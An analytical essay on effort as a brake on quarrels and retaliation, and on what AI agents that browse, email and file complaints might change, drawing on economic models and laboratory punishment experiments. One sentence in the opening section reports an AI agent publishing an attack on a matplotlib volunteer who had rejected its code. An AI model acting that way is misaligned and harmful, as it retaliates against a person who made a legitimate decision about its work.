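# Effort as a restraint on conflict, and what happens when AI agents supply the effort

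## How effort restrains conflict

An effort-based restraint is a limit on conflict that holds because acting is too much trouble, whether or not it is also against a rule or someone's conscience. Effort here means the human time, attention and skill that an action takes, not any fee or penalty. People who feel wronged by a critic, a neighbour or an official can often retaliate lawfully by digging into the other person's past, complaining to an employer or going to court. Mostly they don't, partly because the quarrel isn't worth the hours it would take. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser and an email account, can now do much of that work cheaply. It therefore matters how much the peace between people depended on the work being tedious.

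### The work in a small act of revenge

Suppose a volunteer edits the newsletter of a local history society and turns down an article that a member spent a month writing. The member is hurt and wants the editor to suffer for it. An angry email takes five minutes, but doing real damage takes much more work. The member would have to find out who the editor is outside the society, write something damaging, and put it where people who matter to the editor will see it. The member would also have to complain to whoever has power over the editor, find other people with a grudge, and keep all of this up for weeks, since a single angry post soon disappears from view. The hours below are illustrative guesses.

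| Step | Human hours (illustrative) | What an agent leaves for the human to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find out about the editor: employer, old posts, past quarrels | 3–10 | Supply a name |
| Write a damaging account | 3–6 | State the grievance, perhaps read the draft |
| Place it on a web page, in local groups, in reporters' inboxes | 2–5 | Lend the accounts |
| File three complaints: society committee, employer, charity regulator | 6–12 | Sign them, and answer for their truth |
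| Recruit other rejected contributors | 5–15 | Talk to those who insist on a person |
| Keep going for six weeks, at 3–5 hours a week | 18–30 | Refrain from stopping the agent |
| Total | 37–78 | Perhaps an hour or two |

On these numbers, the member would have to do one to two full working weeks of dull, unpaid work, and hardly anyone with a job and a family will do that over a newsletter. The figures in the right-hand column apply only if the agent agrees to do the work and recipients don't filter out what it sends, and either condition can fail. The case is still plausible, since in 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer for the plotting library matplotlib who had rejected its code.

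By December 2026 the tools the column presupposes were ordinary consumer products. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. They can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, but purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Meta says its rival agent, Muse, can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its users (ABC News, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). A quarter of them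 use it daily, and Meta plans to charge consumers only for extra usage or more advanced models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

People mainly use Muse to shop, but a complaint campaign needs much the same tools: a browser, an email account and something that fills in forms. The companies that supply this labour still have to pay for it. OpenAI has called the features "compute-heavy", but according to Forlini it told reporters that one of its newer models costs about a seventh as much as an older one on the harder everyday tasks. The user saves hours, which the member of the history society was short of.

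### What the hours do

Effort deters people much as a price does. A member who would enjoy revenge about as much as a free evening will not spend fifty hours on it. Mild resentments presumably far outnumber consuming ones, so requiring that much effort prevents most campaigns without anyone having to judge them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies this to reputations in *Levels of Friction* (2025), an essay on what changes when things become easier or harder to do. He argues that fully defending yourself against someone determined to destroy your reputation is far too burdensome, so it is better to impose enough friction that they don't bother. Unlike a price, however, the effort goes to nobody. It also deters people with empty days less than busy people, and it does not stop the few who would spend any amount of time.

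The same fifty hours also impose a delay. Done in spare time, the work takes a month or more, and anger about a newsletter usually fades sooner, though this is common experience rather than a measured result, and some grudges grow with time. The member can also give up at every step in the table. On the second Saturday, they sit down to look for the regulator's complaint form and find that they no longer care very much. With an agent, they need to give only one instruction, on the evening they are angriest, and the agent may finish the research before breakfast. After that, the work continues unless they decide to stop it, whereas working alone they would have to decide repeatedly to continue. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that can "take on ongoing responsibilities", an ability that would be as useful for pursuing a feud as for watching apartment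 listings.

Effort also lets the recipient infer how much the sender cares. A committee that receives four careful pages of complaint has reason to think the writer cared enough to spend a weekend on them. Zvi gives the handwritten thank-you note as a friendly example of this signal. He makes a similar point about refunds, where asking is annoying enough that a shop can mostly assume the request is legitimate. OpenAI advertises a dot that notices a recently bought television selling for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Such a request isn't dishonest, but the shop can no longer infer much from receiving it. If anyone can send four careful pages with little effort, the committee must either read everything or discount everything, and discounting hurts the sincere writer as much as the spiteful one. Reading everything takes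 a lot of time too, because the response burden (the time that a target, court or public body must spend on what someone sends it) does not shrink when the sender spends less time.

Finally, effort caps the number of quarrels one person can run. Someone with ten spare hours a week, whose campaigns take 37 to 78 hours each, can manage between six and fourteen a year if they do nothing else with that time. If each campaign took two hours, the same person could run 260 a year. The cap matters most for people whom the effort does not deter, such as obsessive complainants, because their time is still limited even if they are happy to spend all of it.

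### Restraints that rest on effort, and others

Several familiar limits on quarrels lean on those hours:

- Opponents leave a person's past alone, because the facts about it lie scattered and are laborious to collect (lawyers call this practical obscurity).
- People grumble to friends about a decision and never write to the employer, the platform or the regulator.
- People with small claims do not sue, and their threats to sue carry little weight.
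- Losers accept a decision they could have appealed.
- An argument ends when one side gets tired of replying.
- An angry person stays alone with the anger, because finding and persuading allies is slow.
- Grudges lapse, because keeping track of old slights and acting on them is work.

The legal scholar Harry Surden, in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), described the wider class to which these belong as "latent structural constraints", practical difficulties that follow from the state of technology and make some conduct too hard to happen on a wide scale. Unlike a fence, which is a structural constraint built on purpose, a latent constraint has no builder. Paper court files can contain social security numbers and financial details, but they stayed more or less private because finding this information meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the boxes and reading thousands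 of pages. Searchable court websites removed that labour.

Much of Surden's analysis also applies to quarrels. As long as the effort required prevents some conduct, legislators have little reason to write a rule against it, so the absence of a law is poor evidence that society decided to permit it. When a technology removes that effort, the effect resembles the repeal of a law, except that nobody voted for it. Surden's account fits quarrels less well where it treats such constraints as nearly all-or-nothing, like a car that cannot go faster than 100 miles an hour. Even if a campaign takes fifty hours of work, determined people do put in the hours, and some always have. Cheap labour would therefore probably add many half-hearted campaigns to the few fierce ones, and increase the number of fierce ones.

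Other restraints do not depend on how long a campaign takes. Even if the whole campaign took the member a single minute, conscience might hold them back, because some people think it wrong to ruin an editor over an article, however easy it is. The member may also worry about their own reputation if the society finds out who was behind the campaign, or fear that the editor will respond by revealing something damaging about them. The penalties for defamation or harassment may deter them too, since these apply however quickly the offence was prepared.

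These four restraints mostly survive when agents do the work. Conscience probably restrains someone who must type the cruel sentence more than someone who never opens the draft. Reputation restrains the author of the campaign only if other people can trace it to them. Defamation law protects the editor only as far as the editor has the money and time to sue, though an agent could help with that. Fear of reply might even grow, since the editor can have an agent too. That could make both of them cautious or give them both the means to carry on.

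The custom of letting things go is hard to place in either group. People teach it as a virtue, and some practise it as one, but the usual phrases are about time and effort, such as "life is too short", "it isn't worth it" and "don't waste your breath". When retaliation takes a lot of effort, a forgiving person and a busy person both let things go, and both can call it forgiveness. Nobody, including the person concerned, has to find out which reason is the real one. People seem readier to fight where letting go would harm them. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, cite the anthropologist Jane Collier on agrarian societies such as Spain, where people who overlooked an insult would then be treated as having no honour. One remark about honour cannot settle how far people let things go on principle and how far they do so to avoid effort or harm,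 but it suggests that the second motive plays some part.

If retaliation took little effort, it would become clear who had been forgiving and who had only been too busy to retaliate, though perhaps not soon. Zvi thinks people are slow to adjust when an antisocial act becomes easier, and that norms then change "slowly, then quickly". If he is right, a calm first year or two with agents would be weak evidence that the custom of not retaliating was a moral one.

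### Rules made for one level of difficulty

Zvi's essay also makes the argument in its most general form. It places activities on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 0 is automatic or the default, level 1 is legal and nearly effortless, and level 2 is available but annoying. Levels 3 to 5 run from the illegal or tricky to acts that governments would go to extreme lengths to stop, and level 6 is physically impossible. Laws, customs and institutions grow up around an activity at one level. If the activity moves to another level and the rules stay the same, the incentives that kept the system working can break, because a change in friction can alter the nature of an activity as well as its amount. Zvi argues that current AI largely moves tasks from level 2 to level 1, or makes them so easy that they are effectively at level 0.

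Lawsuits are Zvi's clearest example for conflict. Filing or defending against one is mostly level 2, expensive and annoying, and the legal system in effect assumes this. If agents handled the filings, many more suits would be worth bringing, and threats to sue would become credible. Legal provisions that exist on paper but often make little sense in practice would start to apply. The courts might be overwhelmed. Zvi grants that defence gets cheaper too, but he calls this "a highly incomplete solution" and doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a judge still has to decide each case, and the defendant has to live with the suit until then.

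His evidence is a set of examples of varying strength. Job applications are the closest match. Applying used to be tiresome enough that an employer could advertise a post and read every application. In software, he reports, AI-assisted applications now swamp the public portals, and candidates make progress only through routes that restore some friction. He also uses sports betting in America to show how sharply participation can rise between level 2 and level 1. This is a weaker match because the law, the advertising and the phone apps all changed together, so the rise cannot be attributed to convenience alone. Although neither example involves a quarrel, together they make it plausible that rules for disputes will fail in the same way, but they do not show how large the failure will be.

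### People with just complaints

Friction is still not good in general. Zvi starts from the principle that more of it is bad by default, and wants any new friction a system needs to waste as little as possible. An author whom the editor really did treat unfairly, or a tenant whose landlord kept a deposit without cause, has to put in the same hours as a member with a petty grudge. Surden argues that structural constraints in general block harmless and even desirable conduct along with the unwanted kind, because they apply whatever a person's motive.

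The loss may be large. Felstiner and two other sociologists of law divided the making of a dispute into naming (recognizing an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that person for a remedy). A dispute exists once the other side rejects the claim, in whole or in part. Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and the sociologists suggested that American society might have too little open conflict, with too few wrongs "perceived, pursued, and remedied".

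Felstiner and colleagues also found that most potential disputes end early, when people do not notice the injury, do not blame anyone for it, or tell only their friends. They attribute this more to perception, personality and social position than to the effort of complaining. If they are right, a machine that only files complaints would leave most silent grievances unvoiced. They suspected that help at the last stage, such as waived court fees, could widen inequality, because it reaches only people who have already got through the earlier stages. AI agents may also help at those earlier stages. In OpenAI's examples, the dot detects the unexpected rise in the internet bill and the television's new price before the user has noticed anything to complain about.

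## What economic models predict when conflict becomes cheap

A threshold model is the simplest way to quantify how effort restrains conflict. Each person with a grievance would give up some number of hours to retaliate, and they act only if retaliating takes less time than that. Suppose there are 10,000 grievances, and the hours people would give up follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. Most people are only mildly annoyed (63% would give up less than an hour), and a few are furious. The share who would give up more than c hours is e^(−c). If each act of retaliation takes up two hours of its target's time, the model gives the following figures.

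| Effort cost of acting | People who act | Response burden | Average value of an act to the person acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 67 | 134 hours | 6 hours |
| 2 hours | 1,353 | 2,706 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 hour | 3,679 | 7,358 hours | 2 hours |
| 0.1 hours | 9,048 | 18,096 hours | 1.1 hours |

When the time a person must spend on each act falls fiftyfold, from five hours to six minutes, the number of acts rises about 134-fold. The time needed to respond to them grows by the same factor, from about 134 hours to about 18,100, while the average act matters far less to the person behind it. Even an agent that leaves its user an hour of work per act raises the number of acts 55-fold.

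The size of the jump depends on the shape of the curve, which is a guess here, though laboratory experiments on the price of punishment give some idea of the real one. The jump is smaller if more people are furious enough to retaliate even when it takes hours. Replacing e^(−c) with (1 + c)^(−2), which has the same mean but a fatter tail, gives 278 people at five hours and 8,264 at six minutes, a 30-fold rise. If conscience kept nine people in ten from ever retaliating, however little effort it took, the counts under the original curve would drop to about 7 and 905, but the ratio would still be 134.

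The model treats just and petty grievances alike. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that barriers to using the courts keep people from pursuing most of their legal claims. Many of the roughly 9,000 newcomers could therefore have a good case. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in markets, expect agents to lower the threshold of what is "worth doing" and see this mostly as a gain. Early court data are less encouraging, since judges are more likely to dismiss complaints that show signs of AI drafting (*The New Pro Se*, 2026).

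Even if everyone acts sensibly, the combined result can be wasteful. *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell, 1982) pointed out that people deciding whether to sue count their own legal expenses but not the defendant's. In the example, people who act gain on average the equivalent of one hour more than they spend, however much effort acting takes, and each uses up two hours of someone else's time.

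### Contests in which both sides can write more

Targets often fight back, and economists model the result as a contest. In the standard version, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, two sides want the same thing and put in efforts x1 and x2. Side 1's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, x1/(x1 + x2). *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, includes litigation among its examples.

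Let the prize be worth V hours to each side, and let a page of argument take side 1 c1 hours to write and side 2 c2 hours. Each side keeps writing until another page would take more hours than it adds to the expected winnings. Side 1 reaches that point when V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1, and side 2 when V·x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2. Dividing one equation by the other gives x1/x2 = c2/c1, so side 1 wins with probability c2/(c1 + c2). Both sides spend the same number of hours, V·c1·c2/(c1 + c2)². For a prize worth 40 hours, the results are as follows.

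| Who has an agent | Hours per page, side 1 and side 2 | Pages, side 1 and side 2 | Hours each side spends | Side 1's chance | Pages for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| Both | 0.1 and 0.1 | 100 and 100 | 10 | 50% | 200 |
| Side 1 only | 0.1 and 1 | 33 and 3.3 | 3.3 | 91% | 36 |

If both sides get agents, neither improves its chances or saves any time, and the judge has ten times as much to read. If only side 1 has an agent, side 2 writes three pages instead of ten, because further pages no longer improve its chances enough to be worth an hour each.

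Each side still has a strong incentive to get an agent. When the sides are evenly matched, each can expect a prize worth ten hours of work after subtracting the hours it spends. If only one side has an agent, that side can expect 33 hours' worth and its opponent about 20 minutes' worth. Each side is therefore better off with an agent whatever the other does. Once both have one, they are back at ten hours each, and the judge has 180 extra pages to read, a burden that neither side bears.

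*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) makes much the same prediction about lawyers. It cites the precedent of discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but litigators used the growing mass of digital documents to run up their opponents' costs. In a survey of Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little evidence to say how much of the increase was due to digitization. They expect judges facing a flood of AI-assisted filings to take longer over cases or delegate more to assistants.

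The result that total spending stays the same depends on the assumption that only the ratio of efforts affects the odds of winning. A hundred pages against fifty must then give the same odds as ten against five. Corchón explains that the odds must be the same whether effort is measured in hours or minutes, and adds that the meaning of this requirement is less clear if effort stands for attention or quality. The assumption fails if a judge stops reading at page 20. Other reasonable assumptions give worse outcomes. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) contains a model with many contestants, some luck, a fixed share of winners, and costs that rise with the square of effort. In that model, making effort ten times cheaper raises total spending tenfold.

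A one-sided advantage also matters less when each additional page takes more effort than the last. Agents produce the first pages of an argument easily, but a user may have to work harder and harder to find anything new to say. If effort rises with the square of the number of pages, a result in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) implies that a side needing a tenth of its opponent's effort to produce the same number of pages wins 76% of the time rather than 91%.

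### Claims that pay because answering costs more

A claimant can profit from a dispute with almost no chance of winning it. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) describes a claimant who demands $1,000 and has a 1% chance of winning at trial. Filing costs the claimant $25, going to trial would cost another $100, and a defence costs the defendant $200. A trial would bring in only $10 on average, so the claimant would never go through with one, and both sides know this.

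An offer to settle for $180 still works because the defendant's alternatives cost more. Ignoring the suit means losing $1,000 by default, and putting up a defence costs $200, even though the claimant then withdraws. More generally, let f be the cost of filing, b the cost of defence and w the amount at stake. A claimant who is unwilling to go to trial will file whenever f < min(b, w), and the case will settle for min(b, w).

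The same mechanism helps people with good claims that are too small to litigate. Someone with a 70% chance of winning $300 would lose money on average by going to a trial that cost them $250, but can settle for up to $200.

When filing is cheaper, smaller claims become worth filing and one person can file many. Cheaper filing does not increase the settlement for a weak claim, because that depends on what the defence costs. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), the British AI law firm Garfield AI already offers debt-collection services for about £2.

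All this assumes that the target loses a lot by not responding. In court, defendants who do not respond normally lose. Ignoring an angry email has no such automatic result, but a committee or an employer may well believe an unanswered accusation. Rosenberg and Shavell say that their argument holds wherever a claimant will probably prevail unless the target spends more. It also assumes that the claimant wants money. Someone who sues to silence a critic wants to burden the critic with defence costs and does not need a settlement.

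Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, doubted that defence costs could explain all such suits, because a defendant often has to spend very little before the claimant must start spending too. In Bebchuk's model, weak claims win settlements because defendants cannot tell them from strong ones. If a defendant refuses to settle, weak claimants drop their cases but strong ones go to trial.

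Suppose strong claims are worth between $0 and $1,000 at trial after the claimant's own costs, with values spread evenly across that range. A trial costs the two sides $400 in total. If there are no weak claims, the defendant does best by offering every claimant $400, which settles 40% of cases. If one claim in five is weak, the best offer drops to $150, and 85% of strong claimants go to trial. Once weak claims exceed about 29% of the total, the defendant does best by offering nothing.

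A wave of easily filed weak claims would thus make such claims less profitable, and honest claimants would lose their settlements too. The effect depends on defendants being unable to tell weak claims from honest ones. If agents helped them do that, for instance by checking a claimant's story against the documents, honest claimants would recover most of what they had lost.

Threats from agent users may also deserve to be taken more seriously. The economist Rasmusen argued in 1998 that a claimant who has paid for legal work in advance can credibly threaten to continue, since doing so costs little extra. Rasmusen's example was a company whose salaried lawyers have nothing else to do. An individual with a flat monthly subscription to an agent is in much the same position.

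### What readers can still infer

A careful complaint once took work, which gave defendants and committees some help in sorting claims. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the classic account of how such effort can carry information. It does so when the effort is easier or more worthwhile for people with the quality the reader is looking for, so that they make the effort and others do not. In the threshold example, the average grievance is worth one hour to its owner. A complaint that took five hours to write comes from someone who values it at six hours on average. For a complaint that took six minutes, that average is 1.1 hours, so the reader learns almost nothing from receiving it.

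The best-measured test of what happens when such a signal becomes easy to produce comes from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, split at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal engaged with the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent reading the post and writing.

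Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half on a proposal, but how long they spent was still informative. The same person wrote a better-tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers evidently relied on tailoring to judge applicants. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when bids averaged $149.

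Afterwards, the same improvement was worth only about $15. Proposals written by the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 on an 18-point scale of tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. Tailoring no longer predicted a good result. The time an applicant spent still did, but employers could not see it.

Applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the number employers seriously considered rose from 12 to about 17, so employers read more applications but passed over a larger share of them.

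Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulating what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total surplus, the combined gain to workers and employers, fell by only 1%. Most of the harm was to able workers, who lost jobs to cheaper, less able ones.

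The before-and-after figures are weaker evidence of cause than the simulation, because other things changed too. For example, newcomers who had never won a job sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% after it. The figures also come from hiring rather than from disputes. An employer can skip 46 applications without penalty, but a court or regulator usually cannot skip complaints, so the burden of responding should be harder to avoid in disputes. The loss of information seems likely to carry over, since it requires only that the reader cannot see the effort.

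Other studies of hiring found somewhat different results. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the same platform and found that access to the writing tool made cover letters better tailored and increased callbacks. Weaker writers' letters improved most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), by contrast, language models improved weaker applicants' letters but did not get them more interviews. Once recruiters learned that applicants used such models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

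Cowgill's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* argues that whether a signal collapses depends on who gains most from the new tool. It found conditions under which generative AI reveals skill more sharply because skilled people make better use of it. Something similar could happen with complaints. Effort used to deter busy people with serious grievances more than people with nothing else to do, so those busy people would gain a lot from an agent. But they would have to outnumber the mildly annoyed, and in the threshold model they are far too few.

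### Whether cheap retaliation prevents the first offence

The number of grievances has so far been fixed at 10,000, but it could fall if retaliation became nearly certain, because people might take more care not to give offence. Miceli (2008) argues that lawsuits have social value because they give potential injurers a reason to avoid causing harm. On this view, a society has too little retaliation if only 67 in 10,000 wronged people respond.

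The threshold model can accommodate deterrence. When retaliation takes five hours of effort, an offender faces a 0.67% chance of losing two hours, an expected penalty of under a minute. When it takes six minutes, the expected penalty is 1.8 hours. If offenders' gains also follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, offences fall from 10,000 to about 1,660. But acts of retaliation rise from 67 to about 1,500, and the response burden rises from 134 hours to 3,000. If each act took five hours from its target rather than two, the harsher penalty would reduce offences to about 112 and acts of retaliation to about 100, still somewhat more than the original 67.

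Retaliation deters wrongdoing only if it falls on people who have done something wrong and could have known better. The difference between the penalty for offending and the penalty for behaving well is what deters an offender. The newsletter editor in the history society did nothing wrong by turning down a weak article. If people routinely retaliate against such decisions, editors learn to accept weak articles, referees to pass bad papers and teachers to raise grades. Miceli concludes that a lawsuit's value to the person bringing it generally has no relationship to its value to society, so there may be too many suits or too few. Courts at least try to separate the guilty from the innocent before they impose a penalty, but an agent that files complaints based on one person's account has much less evidence for doing so.

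### Cheap defence and cheap bargaining

If AI agents reduce the effort of attacking, they should also reduce the effort of defending. In the contest, an agent for the weaker side raises its chance of winning from 9% back to 50%, which benefits people who face a better-equipped opponent. But the judge then has 200 pages to read instead of 36. In the threshold example, the time needed to answer each act would have to fall from two hours to less than a minute to keep the total burden at 134 hours. Some answers can be that quick, such as a form reply to an obviously baseless complaint. But an employee whose manager has received an accusation against them will want to read the answer before it goes out, which is likely to take longer.

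Cheap defence could help most against nuisance suits. A suit without merit loses money when defending it costs less than filing it, and part of the filing cost is a court fee that AI agents can't reduce. In 1985, Massachusetts charged $55 to file a civil suit in its state courts. If an agent could defend such a suit for $20, the defendant would pay at most $20 to settle, and the claimant would lose at least $35. Complaints to employers and regulators are often free to file, so no fee deters them.

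Rosenberg and Shavell describe other defences that work well against suits in bulk. A defendant facing 1,000 similar suits can prepare the common facts once for $20,000, then spend $50 on each case. That averages $70 per case, which leaves little to extort. Fighting one suit at a loss can also be worthwhile if it earns the defendant a reputation for toughness. Both methods favour companies and institutions over an individual who faces one determined opponent. If the loser pays the winner's legal costs, as in Britain, nuisance suits never occur in the model, though in practice British winners seldom recover all their costs.

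Perhaps the most hopeful prediction is that easier negotiation will end disputes before they take much effort. When two evenly matched sides fight over a prize worth 40 hours, they spend a total of 20 hours fighting. If the prize can be divided, splitting it would leave both better off, but they often don't because negotiating also takes effort. Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Probabilistic Dispute Resolution, and the Small-Claims Wasteland*, observes that an hour of a lawyer's time can cost more than a wronged customer's claim. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to start negotiating earlier, run many negotiations at once and keep them going for longer, because agents are limited by computing power rather than human time.

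Agents' ability to hold out indefinitely with almost no effort could also delay agreement. Economists usually assume that bargainers make concessions partly because they are impatient. Two agents that can wait have less reason to compromise, unless their users set a deadline. Easier bargaining also doesn't make the terms fair. If only one side has an agent in the contest, that side can expect to gain 33 of the 40 hours' worth by fighting, so it will accept no less in a settlement. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect of agents on welfare an open empirical question, and they warn of congestion when messages take so little effort that too many people send them to the same recipients.

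An early settlement also requires something that one side can give and the other would accept. Disputes over money usually meet this condition, since a landlord, for example, can return half a deposit. But the member of the history society wants the editor to suffer, so the editor's agent has nothing to offer unless an apology would be enough.

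## Laboratory experiments on the price of punishment and revenge

The threshold model relied on a guess about how many more people retaliate as retaliating gets easier. Economists have measured similar relationships in the laboratory since the early 2000s, mostly by having students play a sharing game for small sums of money. Punishing another player takes only a few keystrokes, so the punisher pays a fee, which stands in for the hours a real quarrel takes.

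### One round of the game

In a public goods game, each player earns most by contributing nothing, but the group earns most if everyone contributes. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a typical version. Four players receive 20 tokens each and simultaneously decide how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total. The players then see what the others gave and can assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target.

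Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth, the free rider, contributes nothing.

| What happens | Each of the three | The fourth player | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| The fourth contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Each of the three then assigns the fourth 2 points | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| The fourth hits back with 2 points each | 16 | 20 | 68 |
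| Nobody contributes and nobody punishes | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Free riding gains the fourth player 12 tokens, so four punishment points cancel the gain and six leave the player with a loss. The six points also destroy 24 tokens, twice what the free riding cost the group. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group recovers those tokens in two rounds, provided it stays together that long. Herrmann and colleagues gave players no separate chance to retaliate, but if the free rider retaliated with six points at the same prices, the group would end up poorer than if nobody had contributed and nobody had punished.

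A purely selfish player would never pay to punish someone when the group is about to split up. Many people pay anyway, which suggests that they get some satisfaction from punishing. Economists therefore began to ask whether people buy less punishment when its price goes up, as they do with most goods.

### How much more people punish when it is cheaper

Players in an experiment by Anderson and Putterman (2003), *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, punished less when punishment cost more. The experiment put 216 participants into new groups of three in each of five rounds. No two people met twice, so nobody could punish in the hope of better treatment later. Removing one experimental dollar from another player cost between nothing and $1.20, and each player's price changed from round to round. On average, players removed more than $3 from each of the other group members when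 it was free, $1.95 at a price of 5 cents, $0.49 at 60 cents and $0.38 at $1.20.

Players used 56% of their chances to punish when it was free and 16% at the highest price. Every player had to type a number, even if it was zero, so free punishment took no extra effort either. Even when punishment was free, players aimed it mainly at those who had contributed less than the others, and they punished worse offenders more. This is mildly reassuring because it means many people don't hurt others simply because they can.

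The price mattered less to some players than to others. Anderson and Putterman's statistical model sorted 31% of the players into a group that almost never punished. Many players said afterwards that punishing was irrational or wrong. Another 47% responded to both the price and the offence. The remaining 22% punished heavily at every level of contribution, although they too bought more punishment when it was cheaper.

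In *The demand for punishment*, Carpenter (2006) ran a 15-round experiment with 72 students at Middlebury College. The price of removing one unit from another player ranged from a quarter of a unit to four units, rising over time in half the sessions and falling in the rest. In the sessions where it rose, players had stopped punishing completely by the last three rounds. Across all sessions, a 1% increase in price reduced the punishment players bought by 1.22%, or by 0.79% after adjusting for how little the target had contributed and several other factors.

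In the threshold model, a fiftyfold fall in effort produced 134 times as many acts of retaliation, or 30 times as many with a fatter tail of furious people. If Carpenter's adjusted figure held across a fiftyfold fall in price, punishment would rise about 22-fold, compared with nearly 120-fold using the unadjusted figure. In Anderson and Putterman's data, punishment rose only about fivefold as the price fell 24-fold, from $1.20 to 5 cents. On this evidence, the version of the model with the fatter tail looks closer to the truth.

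The comparison is rough, partly because the experiments measure how much damage people bought rather than how many people acted. They also tested only low prices. Anderson and Putterman exchanged each experimental dollar for 25 real cents, so the most expensive unit of punishment cost a player 30 cents. In the threshold model, 16% of people act when retaliation takes a little under two hours, and the largest proportional jumps in that share come at much higher levels of effort. No laboratory has charged a student the equivalent of the fifty hours that a campaign against the newsletter editor would take.

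Carpenter also found that price affected some punishers more than others. He identified 22 players who contributed well and punished free riders, and 23 "hypocrites" who contributed little but punished others for doing the same. A 1% price increase reduced the hypocrites' punishment by about 1% and the contributors' by only a third of a percent. The groups are small, but if the pattern holds, cheap punishment draws in a disproportionate number of people who contribute little themselves.

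More punishment does not necessarily leave anyone better off. Anderson and Putterman used three sets of prices for punishment. A player would earn $10 if nobody contributed or punished, and $18 if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished. Average results under the three sets of prices were as follows:

| Prices a player might face | Average contribution out of $10 | Average damage bought per target | Average earnings |
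|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 cents | $6.76 | $1.88 | $11.36 |
| 0 to 120 cents | $6.31 | $0.99 | $12.44 |
| 30 to 70 cents | $6.34 | $0.38 | $13.97 |

Players contributed the most where punishment was cheapest, but they then lost about $4 of the $15.41 they had earned from contributing. Where punishment was never cheap, they contributed slightly less but kept far more.

*The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (Egas and Riedl, 2008) found a similar result with an unusually broad group of participants. The experiment varied how much punishing cost the punisher and how much it hurt the target. Cooperation held up only when punishing cost little and hurt a lot. People also earned least under those conditions, because punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. An AI agent moves a quarrel towards those conditions because it saves the attacker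 time, while the target still has to spend time responding.

Nikiforakis and Normann (2008) found more support for strong punishment in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*. They held the price of a punishment point at one token and varied the damage it did from one to four tokens. Contributions rose with each increase in damage, and at the strongest setting nearly everyone contributed and groups earned more than they did without punishment. Weak punishment did not stop contributions from falling and left people worse off than no punishment. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, which gave higher contributions some time to make up for the damage. Targets could not retaliate in any of these designs.

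### When the target can hit back

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, gave each round an extra stage in which players learned who had punished them and could punish them back. Punished players retaliated about a quarter of the time. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a game without punishment.

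*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), a working paper, includes sessions in which the groups changed every round. By the last round of these sessions, players contributed an average of 3.1 out of 20 tokens when revenge was possible, 1.8 when nobody could punish, and 9.3 in a control session where people could punish but not hit back. The control session had only 12 players, but Fehr and Gächter, who made this game a standard experiment, had found an average of about 12 tokens with a larger group. Most revenge did not exceed the original punishment. Of the punishments that drew a reply, 55% drew exactly as many points in return and 13% drew more.

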